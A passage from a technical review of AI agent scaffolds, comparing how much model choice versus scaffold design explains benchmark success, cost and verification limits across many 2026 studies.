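The formula overestimates success when some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used a public collection of attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. An older 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved them 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts that it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

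Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Mixing attempts from this Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model added 1.6 points, compared with the about 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent.

The scaffold must also pick out the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, but choosing the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. On many problems, correct answers were too rare to be the most common.

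A check can find a rare correct answer, but if it also accepts some wrong ones, extra attempts soon stop helping. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on every problem. The check accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the scaffold picks at random from the accepted answers. Iyengar's formula then gives the last column of this table:

| Attempts | Success with a perfect check | Success with the imperfect check |
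|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 71% |

In the long run, the success rate can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08) ≈ 71%. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming benchmarks. They accepted any program that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests but fail the thorough ones. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

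Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass the ordinary tests more often (31% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B), which looks like the opposite result. Both results can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4o were right 87% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 4% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

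Formal proof checkers are close to perfect, but most tasks have nothing like them. Language models are often used as judges instead, and adding more judges doesn't always help. In a set of mathematics problems that Iyengar studied, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Asking for nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, although it added as much as 4.8 points on graduate-level science questions.

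Checks can also reject good work, which matters most when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an agent fixed 32.5% of issues with one try each. When a language-model judge screened those repairs at a fixed threshold, the figure dropped to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not submit another.

Trying again is also not always worthwhile. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and accepted answers to hard problems are more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that once they accounted for the harm from a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When that harm exceeded the benefit of a correct program, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

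## How much of an agent's result comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

Large gaps such as Mingbird's over goose come from one team's choice of models, scaffolds and tasks, so they don't show how much scaffolds matter in general. Other teams have tested many models with many scaffolds. Some concluded that the scaffold matters more than the model, while one found that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in results. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different kinds of variation.

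### Splitting the variation into parts

Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks under two scaffolds, with these scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 70 | 76 | 73 |
| Average | 60 | 68 | 64 |

Variance decomposition divides the scores' variation around their overall average, 64, among possible sources. Model A averages 9 points below 64 and model B averages 9 above. Squaring this difference and counting it once for each of the four scores gives 4 × 9² = 324 for the model. The scaffold averages are 4 points above and below 64, so the same calculation gives 4 × 4² = 64 for the scaffold.

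If these two effects added up, A would score 64 − 9 − 4 = 51 under scaffold 1. It scored 50, and the other three scores also differ by one point from the sum of the effects. These differences are the interaction effect, which depends on the particular pairing of model and scaffold, and their squares sum to 4 × 1² = 4. The interaction arises because A gains 10 points from the second scaffold and B gains only 6.

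The total is 392, so the model accounts for about 83% of the variation, the scaffold for 16% and the interaction for 1%.

Agents also get different results when they repeat the same task, since a model normally picks its words partly at random. If researchers run every pairing several times, they can measure this noise separately. The score of model m under scaffold h in run s is then

score = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s),

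where μ is the overall average, α the model effect, β the scaffold effect, γ the interaction and ε the noise. With only one run per pairing, the noise gets mixed into the other parts.

Squaring gives large gaps a lot of weight, so one poor scaffold can dominate the result. Suppose we add a third scaffold, under which A scores 20 and B scores 40. B still leads A by about 19 points on average, almost the same as before, but the model's share falls from 83% to under 25%, and the scaffold's rises from 16% to 75%. The shares therefore depend on which models and scaffolds someone chose to test.

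### Gaps on a public leaderboard

Many of the largest reported gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models on multiple benchmarks and records accuracy and cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Several benchmarks have both a specialist scaffold and a generalist one, which acts by writing and running Python code. The table gives the results for one Anthropic model, taken from the leaderboard's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*.

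| Benchmark | Generalist scaffold | Other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software bugs) | 34.0%, $128 | SWE-Agent: 68.0%, $506 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research papers) | 33.3%, $85 | CORE-Agent: 37.8%, $97; Claude Code: 62.2%, $68 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 74.5%, $178 | Open Deep Research: 30.9%, $452 |

Neither type of scaffold is consistently better for Sonnet. It fixed twice as many bugs with SWE-Agent as with the generalist scaffold, but SWE-Agent cost four times as much. On GAIA, the generalist scaffold scored almost 44 points higher and cost less than half as much.

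Some of these gaps may come from faults in the scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is. They also discarded one customer-service scaffold after finding that data had leaked into it.

Gundlach and colleagues used data from the same leaderboard, by then covering 18 models, to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the results. They fitted a regression of this form, where p is the share of tasks solved:

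ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(cost) + benchmark effect + (model effect or scaffold effect)

Without the last term, the formula explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the model did.

The regression compares results at a given cost, so it doesn't show that choosing a scaffold generally matters more than choosing a model. Stronger models tend to cost more per token, so the cost term absorbs part of their advantage, and the model effect measures only how much better a model does than its cost would predict. Scaffolds also affect cost, so the cost term absorbs some of their effect too, but the comparison is still about which choice gives more accuracy for the money rather than which raises accuracy.

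The leaderboard's design may also favour scaffolds. Most scaffolds run on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each scaffold's effect to that benchmark alone. It gives each model a single effect across all benchmarks, even if the model is good at programming and bad at web research.

Gundlach and colleagues' findings on rankings don't depend on the regression. On GAIA, two models had about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved from one scaffold to the other, where 50% would mean no relation between the two rankings. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best with CORE-Agent tended to do worse than others with Claude Code. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, stayed largely the same.

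### Two controlled experiments

Leaderboard results mix scaffolds that different teams built for different purposes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled, preregistered comparison. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions under three scaffolds, usually three times each. The first scaffold was ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. The third had the model write a full plan before using any tools.

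The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the 86 harder questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Failed runs counted as wrong | Runs with a known software fault left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault stopped some runs of the Anthropic models when they fetched web pages, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong makes the structured scaffolds look worse than they were. Leaving those runs out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, but they may have involved harder questions. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

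Even then, not all of the gap between scaffolds comes from how they organise the work. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. For Opus and Sonnet, both structured scaffolds clearly beat ReAct, so the difference in tools could explain much of the result. Chance alone would also produce a positive gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, because that gap can't be negative. This matters most for small gaps such as GPT-5.5's.

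In their medical experiment, Wang and colleagues tested five models and five scaffolds in 8,025 runs. They averaged the scores over tasks before splitting the variation into its sources. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12%, and noise between repeat runs for 18%.

The proportions differed a lot between tasks. When agents searched long patient records, the scaffold alone accounted for 25% of the variation in results, or 40% when combined with its interaction with the model. On clinical data workflows, which the agents rarely completed, noise accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

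On clinical calculations and record searches, much of the scaffold's effect came from whether the agent submitted an answer at all. For the same model, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points between scaffolds. Qwen3.6 under the ZeroClaw scaffold, for example, ran out of time in 50 of 96 runs on the calculations. On questions answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

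No scaffold was best for every model. Wang and colleagues compared the leading scaffold with the runner-up in 20 combinations of model and task type, and the lead was statistically clear in only two. In both, the model was GPT-OSS-120B and the leading scaffold was Claude Code.

### When changing the scaffold changes little

Gaps are much smaller when researchers compare mature programming products. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single tool. They also repeated many runs without changing anything.

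Two identical runs on 45 hard programming tasks typically had different pass-or-fail results on 13% of the tasks. Changing the scaffold also led to different results on 13%, and changing the model did so on 26%. Most of these changes cancelled out, with some tasks newly solved and others newly failed. On 445 easier tasks, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between two scaffolds in eight of 12 comparisons.

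The exceptions illustrate interactions between scaffold and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. The model's replies often exceeded the length limit. Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. As a result, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and only one of those succeeded. Raising the limit helped, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Testing OpenCode with only one of these models would have given misleading results.

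In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested each combination of two models and three open-source scaffolds once on 50 command-line tasks. They found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. If identical runs disagreed on 13% of these tasks too, a 5-point difference between two such runs would not be unusual. So the experiment gives no good evidence that any of the three scaffolds was more accurate overall, but it also couldn't have detected a modest advantage.

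METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. In February 2026, it found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex outperformed its own default scaffolds, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as the models (METR, 2026). One of those defaults is a simple ReAct loop, so a commercial scaffold doesn't necessarily get more out of a model.

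Time horizon estimates are imprecise, however. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both scaffolds alike, so comparing them is easier than the interval suggests, though a moderate difference could still go unnoticed.

### How a scaffold's share can be 0.3%

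In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report the smallest published share for the scaffold. They ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, once each. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and their interaction 0.36%. The other 65% was unexplained variation between attempts at the same task.

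These figures can't be compared with the 12% from the medical experiment, because Dan and colleagues analysed single attempts and Wang and colleagues analysed average scores. The earlier two-by-two example shows how much this matters. If we record each attempt as 1 for success and 0 for failure, an overall success rate of 64% gives a variance of 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304. The model effect of 9 points contributes 0.09² = 0.0081, or 3.5% of the variance. The scaffold effect of 4 points contributes 0.04² = 0.0016, or 0.7%.

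With the same scores, the model now accounts for 3.5% of the variance instead of 83%, and the scaffold for 0.7% instead of 16%. Model B still solves 18 more tasks in every hundred than model A. Nearly all the variance now comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck, both of which mostly average out over a whole benchmark.

To make the experiments comparable, the table leaves out the task and noise terms and rescales the rest to 100%. It includes the two experiments and a third by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. We calculated the last row from their published average scores. The shares are approximate, and those for programming still contain some noise.

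| Experiment | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Dan and colleagues, programming | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues, programming | 3% | 88% | 9% |

Once they are on the same footing, the 12% and 0.3% results look fairly similar.

Dan and colleagues' benchmark also left little room for a scaffold to help, because all but one of the nine pairings solved between 89% and 98% of the tasks. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 with OpenCode and 21 with the Pi scaffold, a gap of almost 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. Those tasks were chosen partly because models failed on them, which tends to widen gaps, but a benchmark that most models nearly complete will still hide differences between scaffolds.

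### Which models and scaffolds are compared

The result from Zhang and colleagues conflicts with the other two, mostly because of the models and scaffolds they chose. They picked three models close together on a coding leaderboard and built three scaffolds meant to differ. The minimal scaffold had no retries, checks or compression of old text. The fullest had all of these, plus loop detection and the ability to return to an earlier state.

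On 100 programming tasks, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models.

Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they don't claim that the 7.8 figure applies elsewhere. Within those limits, a firm choosing among three leading models may well gain more from improving its scaffold than from switching models. The experiment deliberately left out much larger differences between models, such as the one a firm faces when deciding whether to replace a leading model with a small one.

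Removing one or two models has a similar effect in the other experiments. In Wang and colleagues' medical record searches, the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models when all five models were included, and 1.45 times when only the three main ones were. In Dan and colleagues' results, leaving out Inkling, the weakest of their three models, cuts the model's share from 80% to about 33%. The remaining scores are so close that much of the variation may be noise.

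Scaffolds that don't work properly with a benchmark can instead make the choice of scaffold seem more important than it is, like the poor third scaffold in the example. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Someone who tested only the minimal version would have concluded that scaffolds matter enormously. Some differences on public leaderboards may have similar causes.

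In an extreme case, the scaffold does everything the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also mainly checked the format of the results, so invented records could pass.

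When the researchers gave these decisions to the models and checked the records themselves, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open-weight models. Neither change was enough alone. The original scores were a fair measure of the scaffold's reliability but contained almost no information about the models.

### Larger effects on cost

A scaffold often affects how much a task costs more than whether the model completes it. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. The model completed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

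A scaffold affects cost through the instructions and tool descriptions it sends with every model call, the history it keeps and the number of calls the model makes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the growing history made mini-SWE-agent use the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

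Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as goose, at similar accuracy. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and goose used about 28,000.

Some of that gap probably comes from how tokens were counted. The published averages work out to about 750 tokens per turn for goose with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent's instructions exceed 750 tokens. So goose's total may well leave out text that OpenCode's includes. Vats and Golev count repeated text for OpenCode, even when the provider has stored it, but for goose they rely on a single total that they can't break down. They say differences in accounting probably contribute to the gap, but they consider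 the 40-fold ratio robust.

Token counts can also exaggerate differences in price, because providers charge less for text they have already processed. Two vendors in Liu and Han's study charged 3% and 29% of the normal price for it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's costs for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leave out this discount, according to its page for the benchmark, so scaffolds with long histories look more expensive than they are. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in the leaderboard's data where a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, though the difference might be smaller at the prices customers actually pay.

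Dan and colleagues found smaller differences in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Builders choosing among working scaffolds can more realistically expect token use to differ by a factor of two to four than by 40 or 100, and some models will show almost no difference.

### Compute-equivalent gain

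In 2023, Davidson and colleagues used compute-equivalent gain to measure improvements made after training, such as scaffolding. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the addition. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson's team found gains of 10 to 100 times for some techniques. The gain was about tenfold for LATS, a scaffold that has the model explore several possible sequences of actions.

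Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score by 10 points. If training with ten times as much compute would also add 10 points, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 10. On a benchmark where each tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same 10-point improvement is a compute-equivalent gain of 100. The gain can therefore be large because the scaffold is very good or because extra training does little for that kind of task.

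The measure makes it easier to compare spending on scaffolds with spending on training, but each figure applies to a particular model and task. OpenCode led by 14 points with one model and trailed by 9 with another, so a single figure for a scaffold would be misleading. The 2023 results also involved older models and much simpler scaffolds.

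## Do weaker models gain more from the surrounding system than stronger ones?

The same scaffold can help one model and hinder another, and there are two simple hypotheses about which models benefit. Under the substitution hypothesis, a scaffold does work that a weak model can't do, so its benefit shrinks as models improve, and a weak model in a good system can nearly catch up with a strong one. Under the complementarity hypothesis, a scaffold offers tools and instructions that take skill to use, so strong models gain most and the gap widens.

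The answer can depend on how researchers measure the gain. If a scaffold raises a weak model's score from 10% to 20% and a strong model's from 80% to 90%, both gain 10 points. The weak model's score doubles, while the strong model's rises by only an eighth. But the strong model's failure rate halves, while the weak model's falls only from 90% to 80%.

### Four models looking for security flaws

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) gave the same help to four models of different strengths. The models searched about 150 files of a production program for undisclosed security flaws. Each model reviewed its own findings in a separate session, and a flaw counted only if it passed further review and a practical demonstration.

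In one condition, the models had a prompt that did little more than ask for vulnerabilities. In another, they had a detailed prompt, with categories of flaw and advice on avoiding false alarms, plus a map of which functions in the program call which others and where outside input enters. The researchers ran every condition twice and weighted each flaw by severity, from 5 for critical to 2 for low.

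| Model | Weighted score, minimal prompt | Weighted score, detailed prompt and map | Change | Flaws found, minimal prompt | Flaws found, detailed prompt only | Flaws found, detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small) | 54 | 100.5 | +86% | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-tier) | 118 | 160.5 | +36% | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, cheap) | 258.5 | 309 | +20% | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
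| GPT-5.5 (frontier) | 305.5 | 311.5 | +2% | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The percentage gains fall steadily as the models get stronger, as substitution predicts. But the three weaker models gained about the same number of points (46.5, 42.5 and 50.5), and their percentages differ mainly because they started from different levels. The main difference is that the strongest model barely improved.

The headline comparison also changed the prompt and the map together. With the detailed prompt alone, GLM gained most, finding 134% more flaws, compared with 62% more for the weaker Gemma. Adding the map removed most of GLM's gain, and only Gemma found more flaws with both than with the prompt alone.

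Two runs are too few to measure these effects reliably. With the detailed prompt and map, GLM found fewer flaws than with the minimal prompt in the first run (29 compared with 36) and more than twice as many in the second (55 compared with 25). GPT-5.5 also found fewer in one run and more in the other. The share of its reports that were false or unresolved fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, while GLM's rose from 13.3% to 29.4%. When different software built the map, GPT-5.5 found 11 more flaws than with the minimal prompt, and Composer found one more.

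The main results come from one codebase. In a small test on 21 files from other projects, written in different programming languages, each of the four models found the known flaw in one or two more files when it had the map. This suggests that the map can help on other codebases, but it doesn't suggest that the map helps weak models most.

### The narrowing spread on SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, seem to support substitution too. In results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33.6% to 53.6% of the bugs, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%.

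The Opus range mixes two models and covers three scaffolds, while the Claude 3.5 Sonnet range covers six. The Opus scores are also closer to the ceiling, which leaves less room for scaffolds to differ. Most of the narrowing comes from one entry, the 33.6% scored by a version of SWE-agent dated June 2024. The other five scaffolds scored between 49.0% and 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a spread of 4.6 points, which is almost the same as the 4.4 points for the Opus models.

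Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, made a better comparison from the same benchmark by tracking individual scaffolds across models. OpenHands, a full-featured scaffold, beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model left less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller lead. OpenHands' lead equalled 29% of the bugs that mini-SWE-agent left unfixed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 16% with Claude 4 Sonnet. For another scaffold, however, that share hardly changed (22% and 21%).

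Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, still vary widely between scaffolds. Guo and colleagues report a range of 15.7 points for GPT-5, 18.4 for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different teams submitted these results under different conditions, but there is no sign in them that scaffolds matter less for recent models.

### Where stronger models gain more

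Which hypothesis holds may depend on the kind of task. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a more complex scaffold. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, the weakest Qwen model scored about 6 points higher in OpenCode, and the strongest scored 2.7 points higher. Among the DeepSeek models, those in the middle of the range gained most from OpenCode, and the strongest scored about the same in both scaffolds (34.3% and 33.7%).

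On two other kinds of task, writing a whole program from scratch and completing open-ended jobs with existing code, only the more capable models consistently did better in OpenCode. The samples were small, at 70 and 54 tasks, but Hu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Fixing a bug usually follows a familiar routine and changes a few files, so a strong model needs little help. Building a program takes much more planning and testing, and a weak model can't make good use of what OpenCode adds.

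Graph retrieval also helped larger models more in the GraphRAG-Bench experiment, adding almost five points for them and about one for a 3-billion-parameter model. But in the retrieval scaling law study, retrieving plain documents helped smaller models more on most benchmarks.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, note that on the harder questions in Starace's GAIA experiment, the most capable model gained most from the scaffold. Starace had predicted before running the experiment that better models would depend less on the scaffold. In Starace's regression, the scaffold that required a full plan before starting multiplied Claude Opus 4.7's odds of a correct answer by about 3.6 compared with the basic ReAct loop, but cut the odds for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by more than half. In a different subset of the runs, that scaffold had no clear effect on Opus, so the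 size of its advantage is uncertain.

*LongHarness Bench* found the reverse on long inputs, where weaker models tended to gain more. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5% with its best scaffold, while GPT-5.6-sol gained eight points. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found no steady trend in either direction across 432 runs. One frontier model did best with a light scaffold and another with a strict one, while a 2-billion-parameter model was equally stable under both.

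### Help that a weak model has to use, and help it can't avoid

Sometimes mid-strength models gain the most. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had six models work on software bugs while another model used their earlier attempts to write new procedures for them, called skills. Qwen3-32B solved 3.6% of the tasks without the new skills and gained 4.4 points with them. Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained only 2.6.

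Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, more than Opus, but it used the skills poorly. On a separate set of tasks, it loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus, as scored by a judging model. It also drifted further from the instructions as each run went on.

The same model didn't always gain the most. On the skill-based tasks, Haiku 4.5 had the largest gain (15.1 points), while Qwen3-235B gained just 1.1. The gains are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues report each model's best result from three skill-writers.

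A scaffold can help even a very weak model if the help doesn't rely on the model following instructions. Wang and Huang ran four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds, including their own, Mingbird. In the minimal Pi scaffold, the smallest model tried to list a directory 274 times, repeating the same failed command until its context was full. Mingbird disabled the repeated call and cleared most of the context, and the same model then finished the task with a score of 0.786 out of 1. Without Mingbird's rule blocking repeated calls, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411.

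The trend in the experiment also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Mingbird's lead over the best rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest. This looks like substitution, but near-perfect scores with the largest model left Mingbird little room to lead. Over the same range, the gap between the best and worst of the five scaffolds rose from 0.65 to 0.78, kept wide by one scaffold that did badly with every model. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from four model sizes whether scaffolds matter more or less as models grow.

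### Training a model inside its scaffold

If scaffolds complement strong models, they could also strengthen the companies that build those models. Gundlach and colleagues think this is more likely than good scaffolds helping cheap models undercut expensive ones. They expect scaffolds to become costly to design, which would favour firms with more computing power. A developer can also train its model inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, as Anthropic can with Claude and Claude Code. An outside firm would have to train its own model to do the same.

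They present this as speculation. Their leaderboard data can't show that scaffolds help expensive models more. It also can't show that Anthropic already benefits from joint training, though Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark.

On Terminal-Bench, models don't consistently score higher in their developer's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest score in Claude Code (58.0%) and its highest in Meta-Harness (76.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in Google's Gemini CLI. GPT-5, however, did best in OpenAI's Codex CLI. These results don't rule out a benefit from joint training, because a general-purpose product may well score lower than a scaffold tuned for one benchmark.

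Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, ties the model to the scaffold it trains in. They made three versions of each of five scaffold parts, such as the tool descriptions and the way the software manages context, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. From these they chose 18 in which every pair of versions from different parts appeared equally often. They trained some models in one scaffold and others across all 18.

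The scores below are for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general office and file tasks.

| Where the model was tested | Trained in one scaffold | Trained in 18 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| The single training scaffold | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 scaffolds new to both models | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code, also new to both | 46.0% | 49.6% |

The model trained in one scaffold lost almost 12 points when it moved to unfamiliar ones of the same general design. Training across 18 scaffolds removed nearly all of that loss and barely lowered the score on the original scaffold. So lock-in is real, but developers who want their models to work in other companies' software can largely avoid it. Moving to a complex commercial product was harder, and even the more broadly trained model scored about ten points lower in Claude Code.

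Training in a wider variety of scaffolds did not always help. With the same training budget, a 4-billion-parameter model did worse after training in all 243 scaffolds than after training in the chosen 18.

### Scaffolds that models improve

Models can also improve the scaffold while their parameters stay fixed. Typically, a model reads records of past attempts and rewrites the prompts, skills or tools, and the software may test each change before keeping it. In *Harness^2* (2026), this process raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the skills lowered the score to 75.5, a larger drop than removing the scripts or the prompt changes. *ModularRSI* (2026) reports a smaller improvement, from 47.6% to 52.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

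Writing the improvements may not require a frontier model. When Lin and colleagues compared seven models as skill-writers, the average gains they produced differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 produced the largest gain on one benchmark, 3.8 points against 2.3 for Opus 4.6. The gains depended far more on the strength of the model doing the tasks. This weakens the argument that only large developers will be able to afford good scaffolds, at least for improvements of this kind.

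Supervising a task while it is under way takes more ability. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action and could replace it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4 points higher with this setup than with an automatically optimised software scaffold, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 12 points lower. Qwen, the weaker model, replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

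An agent's average score can also improve while it gets worse at some problems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B with an optimised scaffold beat Qwen3-32B with the original scaffold on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, but that optimisation could also leave an agent less able to solve harder problems than before.

### Do stronger models make scaffolds obsolete?

Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will build whatever tools they need as they work, but they think scaffolds will more likely stay important or become more important.

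Some complex scaffolds already add little over simple ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, fixed 76.8% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, while the much larger OpenHands fixed 77.6%. A scaffold can also lower a strong model's score. On the long inputs in *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6-sol scored 60% alone and 40.5% in OpenCode.

Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which ones still help strong models. The task was to write whole programs, and the figures are percentage-point changes in score.

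| Added to the minimal scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of earlier text | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All the parts tested, including plans and skills | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Compression cut input tokens by more than half, but it probably removed requirements that the model needed later. General-purpose helper agents also lowered both models' scores. A part of the system that saves money or helps a small model with limited context can therefore make a stronger model perform worse.

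Parts that correct a specific weakness seem the most likely to become unnecessary as models get stronger. In Wang and Huang's experiment, Mingbird's completion checks added about 0.08 and 0.12 for the two smallest models and almost nothing for the two larger ones, although none of these effects was statistically clear. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Removing a final check before the agent could stop made no clear difference for a 9-billion-parameter model, but for a 4-billion-parameter model it cut the share of unfamiliar tasks in which the agent delivered a result from 88% to 73%. Both models did worse without the file of lessons from earlier attempts.

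Parts that give access to outside information, such as the citation lookup in the bill-conversion study, are harder to replace. Builders who switch to a stronger model should retest the scaffold with individual parts turned off, since some may now be adding expense or reducing accuracy.

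## Can cheap models in a good system match a restricted frontier model at finding software flaws?

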